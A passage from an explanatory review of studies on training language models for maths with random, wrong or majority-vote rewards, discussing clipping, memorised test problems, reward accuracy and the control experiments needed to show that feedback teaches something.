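| The most frequent answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, but the effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models changed little or got worse with random and wrong rewards, and the OLMo models improved clearly only with informative rewards.

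The gain from wrong answers has several possible explanations, though none applies to random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound, and that the student must at least reach a clear final answer to earn the reward. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be right. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which 16.4% of labels taken from a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct.

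### Why random rewards might help

One explanation is that training strengthened a habit that suited this model. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61% of those answers right and 28% of the others. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in as many as 96% of its answers. Making the untrained model start its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19 points.

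This doesn't explain why random rewards would favour the habit, since they are as likely to reward one answer as another. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20% in one update. A token that starts at 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6, but one that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Over many random updates, the model may drift towards whatever it already tends to write.

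The evidence on clipping conflicts. Shao and colleagues found that the improvement became unreliable when they switched clipping off. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model and found that its score often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary random updates were at least 17 times as large as its effect. This difference in size doesn't settle the question, because random updates cancel out on average, while a small effect that always points the same way can add up.

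Chen, Li and colleagues think that stronger students benefit more because random rewards harm them less. Suppose a student makes 16 attempts at a problem. By the researchers' measure, correct rewards would give the successful attempts a total advantage of 4 if there are 8 of them, but only 1.75 if there are 14. Random rewards reduce this advantage to zero on average, so a student that usually succeeds loses less. This helps explain why training on random rewards is more stable for strong students, but not why they improve, because the average advantage is zero in both cases.

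Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newly released set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none word for word. Wu and colleagues then trained it on randomly generated arithmetic that it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards produced at best small and unstable gains.

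Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which was written after the models' training data was collected, the gain from rewards other than correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network. But it treats questions that a model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which partly assumes what it is trying to explain.

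Memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems to test random rewards on versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its initial training. One version started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Four of those runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, account for the gain. For other versions from the same stage of training, the average effect was usually much smaller, and one version lost an average of 11.8 points.

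Mao and colleagues also prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Replacing the answer key would not change the training, so the key can't have caused the average gain. This holds only if nobody uses the key to choose between runs, as a researcher would by training 16 students on random rewards and reporting the one with the best test score. Some of the paper's most striking results are the best scores from several runs, so the averages are more informative.

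How much this feedback helps seems to depend heavily on the student. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2, from shortly before and shortly after a change in its training data, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average, while the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version 13.7. Since both versions trained on the same material, the difference must come from the students.

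In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The students had no problems to solve, so the successful ones may just have learned a better way of responding to maths instructions. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be this superficial, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

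### Learning from one's own majority answer

Rewarding a student for giving its own most frequent answer needs no outside source, but it's more informative than rewarding it at random. If the student gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, its most frequent answer is the right one, and training can make it give that answer nearly every time. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 12.9% to 40.2%. Wu and colleagues found signs that the model had seen some of those problems before, so the true gain may be smaller.

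The method backfires when the most frequent answer is wrong. Suppose the student gives the right answer in 10% of its attempts, one particular wrong answer in 15%, and many different wrong answers in the other 75%. Training rewards only that one frequent wrong answer. The rewards are accurate for 75% of the attempts, because the scattered wrong answers correctly get no reward. But the true positive rate is 0 and the true negative rate is 0.83 (75 out of 90). Their sum is below 1, so training makes the student worse at this problem.

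Reward accuracy can therefore be misleading. At the start of one training run, 92% of the rewards were accurate, although only 37% of the majority answers were correct. In a different run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The damage can also be hidden in average scores. Across three models in another study, students lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

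A small amount of outside checking prevents much of this. In one experiment, student models earned a reward for the majority answer only if Lean could verify a proof of it. One model then averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 after training on the correct answers. In another experiment, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random.

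### Which controls would show that feedback taught something

An improvement after training doesn't prove that the feedback taught the student anything. The best control is to train another copy of the student in the same way, but with feedback that has no useful content. For scores, the control is random rewards, which the published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends as a routine check. For written criticism, researchers could use critiques of other problems or a fixed instruction telling the student to check its work, a control missing from Jin and colleagues' experiments. The control run should keep any filter that uses the answer key.

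Suppose a student scores 50% before training, 62% after training with a weak critic, 59% after training with critiques of other problems, and 66% after training with a strong critic. The student gained 12 points with the weak critic, but only 3 of them depended on what the critic wrote. The strong critic's comments added 7 points, so the weak critic provided 3/7 of the strong one's benefit. Comparing both results with the untrained student's score would instead suggest 3/4. Researchers should also repeat each version several times, because Mao and colleagues' results with random rewards varied a lot between runs.

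Correct rewards sometimes help much more than random ones. For a version of OLMo 2 from near the end of its main training, random rewards added 4.3 points on average and correct rewards added 79.5.

A control that takes less compute is to find the best prompt for the untrained student. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training on random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent MATH-500 gain from training disappeared when they compared the trained model with the untrained one without its usual chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has supposedly improved should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt.

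Researchers also need test problems that are new to the student model, and student models from more than one family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Other models may respond differently to the same feedback.

None of these controls completely separates teaching from elicitation, because informative feedback can also bring out an ability the student already had. The OLMo 2 student that gained 79.5 points started at 2.5%. If its chance of success was the same on every problem, it would have solved about 80% of them at least once in 64 attempts at each. Correct rewards may therefore have made it reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

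Researchers can test for a new ability by comparing the trained student with the best of many attempts by the untrained one. Wu and colleagues did this on their random arithmetic problems, with a reward that gave partial credit for getting close to the answer. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. After training with random rewards, it did not. Llama 3.1 8B didn't exceed its own best of 16 even with correct rewards. The Qwen result is some of the better evidence that feedback can take a student beyond what it could already do, although more attempts would make the test stricter.
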